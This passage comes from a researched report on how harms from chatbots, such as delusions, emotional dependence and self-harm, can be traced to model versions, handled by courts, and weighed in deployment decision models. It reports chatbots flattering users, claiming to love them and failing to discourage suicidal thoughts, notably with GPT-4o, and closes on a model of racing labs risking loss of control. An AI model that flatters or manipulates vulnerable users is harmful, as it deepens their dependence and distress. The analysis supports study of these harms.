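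By month 12 Anna believes that the chatbot is conscious, and her sister looks for help. Model D is the first model to suspect, because Anna was using it when her sister noticed and because it accounts for about half of her 525 hours with the chatbot. But Anna may have spent so long with D because she was already dependent, in which case those hours are partly a result of the harm, or because she had more time after losing her job.

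Complete logs would narrow this down. They might show that the chatbot first claimed to love Anna in month 5, soon after the developer added memory, and that model A never made such claims. That would rule out model A as the source of the claims, but it wouldn't show that they harmed her. That depends on how she would have fared without them, which no one can observe. The nearest substitute is to compare her with other people, such as users who lost their jobs at about the same time but had memory switched off.

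The current model, E, is easier to investigate. The developer can give it Anna's old messages and see whether it also claims to love her. This takes an afternoon but has the usual limits of a replay.

### What investigators usually lack

Investigators often don't know which model a person used. In the study of 185 accounts of chatbot harm, Morrin and colleagues worked from a form that asked relatives and friends which platform the person had been using, but not which version. It also asked when the harm happened, in a free-text field. A date helps somewhat, because a researcher can look up the default model at the time. But some users choose a different model, and no public list includes the changes that developers don't announce.

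A single model name can also cover versions that behave differently. In November 2025, lawyers asked a California court to handle eight lawsuits against OpenAI together, partly because all eight involved "the same version" of ChatGPT, GPT-4o. By then OpenAI had logged at least six updates to GPT-4o's behaviour. According to Fortune (2025), the 16-year-old whose parents brought the best-known case began the conversations at issue in September 2024. OpenAI released several of the updates before he died the following April.

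Once a developer retires a model, outsiders may be unable to test it. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but software developers could still run it at that time. Researchers can study an old model this way, as Nicholls and colleagues did when they gave the original GPT-4o a long conversation with a deluded user. But a model run this way lacks ChatGPT's memory of a particular person, so it may not behave as it did with someone who came to harm. Outsiders probably have no access to the flattering version that OpenAI withdrew after four days.

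Conversation logs are private, for good reasons, but they sometimes survive by accident. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright case about the use of newspaper articles to train AI, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a judge refused to reconsider the order in June, and by October the court had relaxed it. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes the conflict between users' privacy and the need for evidence. OpenAI therefore had to keep records from some of the months in which Morrin and colleagues' accounts of harm cluster, but the copyright order gives health researchers no right to see them.

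Even perfect records might not show whether a chatbot caused the harm, because people already in distress may use chatbots more. In Morrin and colleagues' study, 18% of the accounts gave emotional support or mental health as a reason for using the chatbot, so in some cases the trouble may have come first. The raters also found it hard to judge whether an illness was new. Their agreement on this was 0.35, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

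Comparing heavy users with other people can make a chatbot look harmful when it has harmed nobody. Suppose that 1% of people will have a breakdown whether or not they use a chatbot, and that 30% of them become heavy users as their troubles grow, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 2.9% of heavy users have a breakdown, nearly four times the 0.8% rate among other people.

### Two changes in April 2025

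In April 2025, one update made ChatGPT more flattering and another let it draw on more of a user's past conversations. The timing of both changes roughly fits the cluster of harms that Morrin and colleagues describe, and either could plausibly have contributed to delusions.

OpenAI reversed the update within days but kept the memory change. If only the update did harm, new cases should have tailed off after the end of April, and if memory did, they should have continued. They did continue into the summer, but that could have happened even if memory did no harm. Four days of extreme flattery might have started a decline that people noticed only in July. GPT-4o might also have been too flattering since March and stayed somewhat flattering after the reversal. Or ChatGPT might have had more users. If the harm had appeared within hours, these dates might have been enough to separate the two causes,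 but a long and variable delay makes them hard to tell apart.

Dates can at least rule out a model version, because a cause can't come after its effect. The California teenager died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so that update played no part in his death. If GPT-4o's design was to blame, as his parents allege, earlier versions already had the fault.

The changes may also have interacted. Suppose one user in 10,000 comes to harm with an ordinary chatbot, and adding either flattery or memory alone makes no difference, but adding both raises the number to four in 10,000. Removing either one would then prevent three of the four harms. The whole increase depends on each change, so it can't be divided into a share for flattery and a share for memory.

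In their petition, the plaintiffs allege that persistent memory, flattery, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and a tendency to prolong conversations together made people dependent. A court may not need to separate these features, since OpenAI chose all of them. But a developer that wants to keep memory and make it safe needs to know whether memory was the problem.

### Measuring harm per use

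Another approach is to set individual cases aside and examine whether a type of harm is becoming more common relative to use. A simple count of reports can't show this. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

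An entry can also present an alleged cause as established. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) appeared on the day OpenAI retired the model, many months after the alleged harms. Its AI-generated explanation states that the chatbot's replies "directly contributed" to those harms, which is what the plaintiffs were trying to prove.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more careful procedure. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for each of two periods, and calculates whether harm per use has risen or fallen.

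| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Under the framework, the analyst should leave the trend unclassified if no data exist and the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

In their main case study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans sought support. Nobody publishes that number, so they calculated it from other figures. They first estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, starting from ChatGPT's reported users and its share of web traffic. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations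 in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate how many of those conversations went badly, they used grades that OpenAI had published for its own models. They took the share of undesirable replies to be about 60% for GPT-4o, 20% for the first version of GPT-5 and 8% after the October 2025 update.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | Three times as many |
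| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Total harm rose while harm per use fell, so they classified the trend as mitigating. This usefully corrects the raw counts, which alone suggest that chatbots are getting worse. But they estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the estimated number of conversations by the share of replies that OpenAI graded as bad, so the fall in harm per use depends entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own models. If GPT-5 had received the same grades as GPT-4o, the method would have shown no improvement.

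Mengesha and colleagues used the figures to cover more than they were meant to. They applied GPT-4o's grade to the early months of 2024, before OpenAI had released it, and to every later version of GPT-4o. They also applied OpenAI's figures to rival chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers. They acknowledge most of these limitations and rate their confidence as medium. Using rough guesses about the errors, they put the probability of a mitigating trend at 58.6% and of an escalating one at 9.8%, with the rest "unclassifiable".

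They counted bad replies, which a grader can identify at once. The method would work less well for injuries that take a year to appear. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users in its first year, 3 million in its second and 4 million in its third. Each year it harms one user in 10,000, and each harm becomes visible a year later. In the second year, 100 cases appear among 3 million users, or 0.33 per 10,000. In the third, 300 cases appear among 4 million users, or 0.75 per 10,000. The risk seems to have more than doubled, though the product is exactly as dangerous as before. Dividing each year's cases by the previous year's users gives the correct rate both times, but an analyst has to know the delay to do that.

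Comparing whole years also hides brief episodes. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period. The flattering update began and ended within one week of 2025, so a comparison with 2024 would not show it.

### Records and comparisons that would help

The easiest improvement would be to label every reply with the exact version of the model, its hidden instructions, and whether memory was on. Exported conversations would include these labels. Anna's sister could then give a doctor or researcher a reliable history even if she didn't know the model had changed.

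Developers could also keep a working copy of each version they release, including any they withdraw after a few days, and let approved researchers test it. Long-term logs would have to come mainly from people who agree to share them, because storing logs, unlike storing a model, exposes people's conversations. With the stored models and the logs, researchers could repeat Anna's conversations with and without memory and see what each version would have replied.

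This would show how the versions differed in behaviour. To learn how their effects differed, researchers need to compare people, which they can do when a developer changes the model for only some users. The October 2026 update, for example, reduced flattery on ChatGPT's cheaper plans but not in the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Suppose researchers had been measuring dependence in both groups, and that over the next six months the average score fell from 40 to 34 on the cheaper plans and from 50 to 48 among Plus and Pro subscribers. The two-point fall among Plus and Pro subscribers would reflect other causes, so the estimated effect of the update would be the remaining four points of the six-point fall on the cheaper plans.

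This estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Subscribers may differ from other users in ways that matter, but choosing at random who gets an update first would deal with this. OpenAI may also make another change to one group before the six months are up. Finally, someone has to start measuring before the change, which is impossible if OpenAI announces it on the day.

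The removal of a model looks like an even better opportunity because exposure stops on a known date, but this can go wrong, as it did with GPT-4o. OpenAI first removed it in August 2025 but reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, so nobody could observe a long period without it. By the final removal in February 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o. That would be about 700,000 people, based on the 700 million weekly users OpenAI reported in August 2025, which is enough for a study. But these people had kept using it the longest, and they may not resemble its earlier users.

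Losing the model was itself also distressing. If these users felt worse in March than in January, they might have been grieving for GPT-4o, which wouldn't show that it had been good for them. Some users also built their own replacements, as *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes. A study would have to follow users long enough for the grief to fade, and ask what they had switched to.

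### Evidence that expires

Suppose researchers establish that model A harmed people, but the developer has since moved on to model G. The finding may not apply to the newer model. Safety evidence goes out of date as systems change, and Wallich and Douglas discuss this problem as "AI safety debt".

The comparison with debt works well for slow harms. If a developer releases several models in the time it takes to finish one study, its results will always be several models behind, no matter how many studies it runs at once. It can avoid this only by releasing models less often or by applying old results to new models.

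Old results are more likely to apply to a later model if they concern a behaviour, such as flattery, that the developer can measure again in each new version. This is a good reason to trace a harm to a behaviour or feature even when nobody can trace it to a version. Tracing old harms this way doesn't help with a harm that comes from something new in the later model.

### How courts deal with it

Courts have to decide individual cases even when the science is unsettled. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. California law generally requires the defendant's conduct to have been a substantial factor in the harm, so a chatbot could count as a cause even if an illness or a lost job also contributed.

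The eight cases in the lawyers' petition soon became twelve. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request to coordinate them. The petition had cited an earlier decision that allowed judges to coordinate about 600 lawsuits over breast implants, even though the implants had different makers and designs. Small differences between versions of GPT-4o were therefore unlikely to prevent coordination. But coordination mainly saves effort in gathering evidence and doesn't decide what caused any of the deaths or injuries.

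In the California teenager's case, OpenAI said that a full reading of his chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years before using it. If these facts are correct, he was already at risk, but the chatbot could still have made a difference, because people who are already at risk may also be the easiest to harm.

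No court had resolved this question by early 2026, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. A judge let the lawsuit over the Florida boy who used Character.AI proceed, and the two sides later settled. Courthouse News reported that in April a federal judge allowed a murder-suicide case to proceed alongside a related case in state court. The two courts may therefore examine the same conversations and reach different conclusions.

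Courts have reached verdicts about other products that change all the time. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Such a verdict can compensate people and put pressure on a company, but it provides much weaker evidence than a controlled study would about which feature the company should change.

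Some lawsuits partly avoid the problem of tracing a harm to a replaced model. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed in October, which mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. To prove that a company misled the public, a state may not have to trace one person's illness to one version of a model. It does have to show what the company claimed and what its products were like at the time, so old versions and dated records still matter.

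The classic case on a slow harm from an untraceable product is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. From the 1940s until 1971, doctors gave pregnant women a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed a rare cancer at least ten years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and by the time a daughter fell ill, often nobody could find out whose product her mother had taken. The court held that a plaintiff could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the DES her mother took.

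This rule fits chatbots badly. In *Sindell*, the link between the drug and the cancer was much easier to establish than the name of the manufacturer. The cancer was so rare in young women that doctors had been able to trace it to DES by studying eight patients. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug, compared with none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group. People usually know which company's chatbot they used, but it is harder to show that the chatbot caused a delusion or depression, since both also occur without one. If all four of Anna's models came from the same developer, a court wouldn't need to divide the damages among companies.

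Market shares might become relevant if someone had used several companies' chatbots and the records were gone. But the companies in *Sindell* made the same drug to the same formula, so each one's market share was a fair estimate of its share of the harm. Chatbots differ too much for market share to work that way, since a small companion app might do more damage than a far more popular assistant that people use mostly for work.

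## What decision models say about deploying, piloting and waiting

A developer with a new AI model has to decide whether to release it to everyone, try it on a small group or hold it back, before anyone knows whether it is harmful. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of such choices. Some of the results support releasing quickly and others support caution, mostly because the mathematical models differ in how people find out about a harm and whether they can then stop it.

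### A choice over five years

Suppose a developer plans five years ahead. Full deployment gains 1 a year if its product is safe and loses 5 a year if it is harmful. The product has a 10% chance of being harmful, and it takes d years of use to find out whether it is. Future gains and losses are not discounted.

Start with a harm that stops as soon as the developer discovers it and withdraws the product. Full deployment has a 90% chance of earning 5 in total and a 10% chance of losing 5 a year for d years:

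0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5d = 4.5 − 0.5d

The developer could instead run a pilot with 10% of users, and expand to everyone after d years if the product turns out to be safe. A safe product then earns 0.1 a year during the pilot and 1 a year afterwards, while a harmful one loses 0.5 a year until the developer stops it:

0.9 × (0.1d + 5 − d) − 0.1 × 0.5d = 4.5 − 0.86d

Full deployment is better however long the feedback takes. An average year of full deployment is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so holding back gives up value, and the pilot doesn't produce feedback any sooner.

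Now suppose that the harm continues to year five whatever the developer does, perhaps because schools have rebuilt their teaching around the product. Full deployment is then worth 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0 at any delay, because the developer can't stop the harm after learning of it. The pilot exposes only a tenth of the users to the lasting harm, so it is worth 4.25 − 0.81d.

| Delay before feedback | Harm stops on discovery: full deployment | Harm stops on discovery: pilot | Harm continues: full deployment | Harm continues: pilot |
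|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 | 3.64 | 2.0 | 3.44 |
| 2 years | 3.5 | 2.78 | 2.0 | 2.63 |
| 3 years | 3.0 | 1.92 | 2.0 | 1.82 |
| 4 years | 2.5 | 1.06 | 2.0 | 1.01 |

When the harm continues, the pilot is the best choice only if feedback takes less than about 2.8 years. Sparing nine-tenths of users from a lasting harm is worth 2.25 on average, however long the pilot lasts. But those users also go without a product that is 90% likely to be safe, which loses 0.81 in value for each year of the pilot. These losses grow with the delay and equal the value of the protection after about 2.8 years.

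The ranking depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the model covers ten years instead of five, the pilot ranks first for delays of up to about 5.6 years. If the chance of harm is 20% instead of 10%, the pilot beats full deployment at every delay, even when the harm stops on discovery.

The figure of 5 a year must also include committed harm, since withdrawing a product doesn't heal the people it has already harmed. Suppose each year of full use does lifelong damage worth 20. Withdrawal still prevents new damage, but full deployment is worth 4.5 − 2d and the pilot 4.5 − 1.01d, so the pilot is worth more, however long the delay. The pilot becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 9 a year, the point at which a year of full deployment is worth zero on average.

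The developer could also wait. If it could learn the truth in d years with nobody using the product, waiting would be worth 4.5 − 0.9d. When the harm continues, waiting beats the pilot at delays below 2.8 years, and full deployment beats both at longer delays, so the pilot is never the best of the three. A pilot is therefore justified only if people learn something from use that they can't learn by waiting.

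### If people learn as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people can learn by waiting. In their model, a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best for society, chooses when each industry should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. A disaster, if there is one, comes at a random date, and some of the industries using the technology can't switch back. For example, they suggest that schools may be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it becomes clear that it harms learning.

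The planner becomes more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. In the paper's illustration, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average. Updating by Bayes' rule lowers the 20% to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty. The number of industries using the technology does not affect this learning.

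An industry should switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The planner calculates that loss by multiplying the chance that a disaster strikes now by the chance that the industry can't switch back (one half in the illustration) and by everything the industry would lose from then on. As the danger recedes, more industries should switch, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. The best adoption path is therefore gradual, typically starting slowly and then accelerating.

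It can also be very slow. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher. The faster-growing technology takes longer because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Under the paper's formula, the first industries still adopt it sooner, after about nine years compared with 18 for the slower-growing one. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, however, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

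In this model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The planner could tax use of the technology or keep it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

The model fits slow harms badly in one respect. In the model, a disaster is visible as soon as it happens, so each year without one is evidence of safety. When a harm has a long latency, early years without visible harm are very weak evidence. Emery Hayhurst, a health official, overlooked this when he took 27 months without poisonings as evidence that leaded petrol was safe.

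Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed for simplicity that learning does not depend on adoption, and they argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for emotional dependence, which nobody can observe until people have used the product for a long time. In their conclusion, Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few industries.

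### If people learn only through use

Gans assumes the opposite in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), that people discover harms only by using AI. In the model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share adopted in the first, so a 10% pilot has a 10% chance of revealing the harm and full adoption is certain to reveal it.

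A clean result from a small pilot is therefore weak evidence. If the chance of harm starts at 10%, then after a 10% pilot with no bad news it is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = 9.1%

If the planner can reverse the decision, the best choice is to adopt AI fully or not at all. With the payoffs from the five-year example, a gain of 1 or a loss of 5 per period, a planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 17%. A planner who learns from use should accept a chance of up to 29%. Between 17% and 29%, the first period loses value on average, but the planner learns from it whether to continue, and that information is worth more than the loss.

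If adoption is permanent, use still provides information, but any harm lasts into the second period. A partial start can then be best. With the same payoffs and a 10% chance of harm, the planner should begin with 90% adoption, slightly less than the full adoption that would be best without learning. With an 18% chance, the planner should begin with about 46%, where a planner who couldn't learn would adopt nothing. (These figures come from the model's payoff equations, because some formulas printed in the 2024 manuscript don't follow from them.)

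Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives at a fixed rate without any adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with what a planner who can't learn would choose. An optimistic planner expects AI to do more good than harm on average.

| | Planner can reverse adoption | Adoption is permanent |
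|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially when the planner can reverse it. He thinks learning in the lab works well for drugs and building materials but less well when AI interacts with human behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Many slow harms fit this description, which supports his view that evidence about them has to come from real use.

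Gans's model assumes, but doesn't establish, that any news from the first period arrives before the planner makes the second decision. If the harm takes longer to appear, even full adoption reveals nothing about it before that decision, so the prospect of learning gives the planner no reason to adopt sooner.

Gans also considers the possibility that, by the time a harm surfaces, developers have taken the current design so far that switching to another is difficult or impossible. He suggests funding research on a variety of AI designs so that a safer one is available if needed. For chatbots, this would give some protection against a slow harm that every successor shares.

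### How large a pilot should be

In the five-year example, the pilot and full deployment have the same delay. Gans's objection is that small pilots yield less information, and the detection-lag formula from the first section shows roughly how much this matters. In that section's example, with an eighteen-month latency and 5% of cases reported, recognition took two years with ten million users and six and a half years with one million, which is longer than the five-year plan. If the harm continues regardless, a pilot that runs for all five years without an answer is worth a tenth of full deployment, or 0.2.

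If the developer follows every participant closely, a pilot with a million users needs only a year and nine months and is worth 2.83, compared with 2.0 for full deployment. The next table shows results for pilots of different sizes when the harm again continues to year five and the developer finds every visible case.

| Share of users in the pilot | Delay before the answer | Value over five years |
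|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 years | 0.91 |
| 5% | 2 years | 2.67 |
| 10% | 1 year 9 months | 2.83 |
| 15% | 1 year 8 months | 2.85 |
| 30% | 1 year 7 months | 2.75 |
| 100% | Just over 1.5 years | 2.00 |

A pilot that is too small is worse than releasing the product to everyone, because most people wait four years for an answer. Expanding the pilot beyond about 15% of users exposes more people to the harm and saves very little time, because the eighteen-month latency stays the same. Any size from 5% to 30% gives nearly the same value, so a developer could choose the size roughly but would have to get the monitoring right. The best size would be larger for a rarer harm, and the comparison is reliable only if the guess about latency is accurate.

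If the harm stops on discovery, a 10% pilot is worth about 3.0 even with complete follow-up, while full deployment with ordinary reporting is worth 3.5. For the pilot to be worth more, it would have to produce its answer in less than about 14 months, or 58% of the time that full deployment takes, which is shorter than the latency.

### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by doing, as use expands, and learning by waiting, as time passes at a fixed scale. A regulator sets the rules, and a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. The firm can never scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it bears only part of the harm or takes an outsized share of the gains.

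They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and changes the cap as it learns more. For example, it might allow a million users until a follow-up study reports, then ten million if the study finds no harm. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can do as it likes.

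Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. One is that it gives society the best worst-case guarantee. Society does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it likes risk. No tax or other rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The firm might stay below the cap because it already has bad news about the technology or wants to wait for more information, and if holding back is worthwhile for a firm that likes risk, it is also worthwhile for society.

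The other theorem deals with a regulator who can't promise to stick to a rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would be at least as good for society in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee.

The model also covers a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time has passed. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that early large-scale use and later small-scale use may together reveal less than later large-scale use would. Take the earlier example of a slow and rare harm, which affects one user in a million each year and appears after eighteen months. A two-year study of 100,000 people would probably miss it, and a release to a billion people would show no cases in its first year. Combining these results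 wouldn't reveal the harm, but after two years the billion users would have produced about 500 visible cases.

The theorems don't determine how strict the cap should be, and it is only as cautious as the regulator's own best plan. In the five-year example with a harm that continues, that plan is full deployment whenever feedback takes more than 2.8 years, so the cap would restrict nothing. A regulator who hadn't thought of a particular slow harm would also set the cap too high. The guarantee would still hold, because it compares the outcome with what that regulator would have done.

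Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale the technology back down. This makes holding back more valuable than it would be for a chatbot that its developer can switch off. But they also show that the theorems still hold if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, which is a further reason to go slowly.

Their paper also describes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. Three years of hindsight is good evidence about acute harms but weaker evidence about harms that take years to appear, as their own side-effect example shows.

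### When the developer chooses again and again

A developer makes this choice again with every release. Computer scientists study repeated choices with a model called the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines and doesn't know which one pays best. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. *Regret* is how much more the gambler would have won by playing the best machine the whole time. A good method makes the average regret per play shrink towards zero.

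*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that if each machine's odds stay the same, late results add to regret by an amount that depends on how many plays are still awaiting a result. Suppose a bad machine pays 0.1 less per play than the best one, and at most 1,000 plays of it are ever awaiting results. The delay then adds at most 100 to the regret, however long the gambler keeps playing.

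If the odds can change in any way from one play to the next, delay multiplies regret instead. The paper's method for this case runs a separate copy of the learning program for every play awaiting a result, so each copy learns from only a fraction of the plays. Suppose regret without delay is roughly the square root of the number of plays, or about 100 after 10,000 plays. If every result arrives 24 plays late, the method needs 25 copies, which handle 400 plays each. Each copy has a regret of about 20, so the total is about 500.

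Model releases resemble these problems only loosely, but lessons that arrive after a model has been replaced are likewise less useful when each new model behaves differently. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) shows that when options share measurable features, the added loss from delayed feedback need not grow with the number of features, provided the delays don't depend on the outcomes.

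Manegueu and Vernade (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, found that in the long run delay raises regret by no more than a constant factor, even when some delays are extremely long. But the long run in these proofs means a great many choices, and a developer that releases once every 75 days makes only about 24 in five years.

### When bad news travels more slowly than good news

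Most early work on delayed feedback assumed that good and bad results arrive equally late. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) dropped this assumption, partly because some side effects in clinical trials take longer than others to appear.

The early results can then be misleading. Suppose that option A turns out well for 80 people in 100 and option B for 90. All of B's results appear immediately, as do A's good results, but A's bad results take a year to appear. For the first year A seems to succeed every time, so a developer who follows the data will choose it. Collecting more of these early results only makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

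Lancewicki and colleagues worked out how long a learner has to wait. When delays don't depend on outcomes, the loss from delay can scale with the median delay, the time by which half the results are in. When delays do depend on outcomes, the learner has to wait for nearly all the results, and for a larger share of them when the options differ less. Under the paper's bound, the learner waits for 99% of results if the options differ by 4 percentage points, and for 99.9% if they differ by 0.4 points. They also proved that no method can do very much better. Severe harms from chatbots probably affect a small share of users, so the difference between two models may be far below 0.4 points.

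Some results never arrive. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, studied reports that identify which option produced a result but not when that option was chosen, like a complaint that names a chatbot but not the date of the conversation. Han proved that learning which option is better can become impossible once the share of missing results is as large as the difference between the options. Suppose two models produce identical reports and 10% of the outcomes are missing for each. If all the missing outcomes are good for one model and bad for the other, the models' rates of good outcomes differ by 10 percentage points, but no amount of data will show which model is better.

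This is a worst case. A developer can still compare two versions if it assumes that users report harm from both at the same rate, though it can't check that assumption from the reports alone. Han also found that missing reports of success matter much less than missing reports of failure. A learner that promptly observes the failures of inferior options can manage without ever observing a success. Slow harms from chatbots follow the opposite pattern, since users enjoy the product at once and the damage appears later.

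A further problem arises when choices share a fault. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) describes forecasters who predict one coin toss once, a second toss ten times and a third a hundred times, making all their predictions about each toss before seeing its result. A forecaster who always bets on heads can win back all previous losses with one lucky toss, because the latest toss counts for more than all the earlier ones combined. The best possible forecaster may therefore never pull clearly ahead on average score.

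Their remedy is to compare forecasters only on predictions that each one made after seeing the result of its previous counted prediction. The delays in their problem grow without limit, which is unlikely with chatbots, but the same counting method is useful. If a developer releases a model every three months and harms take eighteen months to appear, it makes 20 releases in five years. If it counts a release only when it already knows how the last counted one turned out, it has three complete results by the end, so 20 releases without a visible problem are much weaker evidence than they seem.

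### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The bandit results assume that the gambler can play again after a loss. Each play leaves the machines as they were, and a method counts as good if its losses become small on average, whatever happened along the way. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning methods with proven guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and essentially work by trying everything.

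*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to illustrate the difficulty. A learner has to choose between actions without knowing which lead to Heaven and which to Hell, and it can't leave Hell after entering. No method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions, because the learner can only find out where an action leads by taking it. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by judging a learner only on what it does after its mistakes. A learner in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because every action available there is equally bad.

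The three economic models handle irreversibility differently. Acemoglu and Lensman give each industry some chance of being unable to switch back, Gans compares fully reversible adoption with permanent adoption, and Koh and Sanguanmoo never let the firm scale down. All three treat the worst outcome as a finite loss, so a planner can weigh it against the benefits. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round and try to maximise the product, so later successes can't make up for a failure. With a 1% risk per release, the chance of avoiding catastrophe across 24 releases is about 79%.

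They prove that in general a learner in this position must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the learner can ask less and less often and still become safe. For a slow harm, though, the developer needs a mentor who already knows what the harm is. A psychiatrist can tell a developer how a chatbot should answer someone with delusions, but nobody can yet give the same advice about an unrecognised harm.

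## Can a developer slow down when rivals do not?

Most of those decision models have a single planner. A real developer has competitors, and if it holds a product back, its users may move to a rival whose product has the same fault. The developer then loses business, and the harm continues anyway.

### What waiting costs the developer that waits

Suppose holding back a new chatbot feature for a year would cost a developer $100 million in profit and spare its users $300 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm straight away, it would wait. But suppose the claims take four years to settle. A company that discounts future payments by 15% a year counts $300 million due in four years as about $172 million today. If the victims can prove only half the harm, that falls to $86 million, and releasing the feature becomes more profitable than waiting, even though the users suffer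 the same harm.

A four-year delay is plausible. Character.AI launched in September 2022 and agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, more than three years later.

Rivals also reduce the benefit of waiting. If four in five of the developer's users would switch to a rival with the same fault, waiting prevents only $60 million of harm and still costs $100 million. Even a developer that cared about its users as much as its profits might then release. With liability, it might wait instead, because the rival would have to pay for harm from the rival's product. But liability is smaller and less certain when harm is delayed, which weakens this incentive to wait.

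A developer that waits can still learn something by watching what happens to its rivals' users. It would need to wait only a few days to see a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but if a harm takes eighteen months to appear, a company on OpenAI's schedule would have to skip seven releases.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar incentive for a different danger, a catastrophic AI failure or loss of control. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A faster lab has a better chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Each lab ignores the losses its speed may cause the other two, so it counts only a third of the damage.

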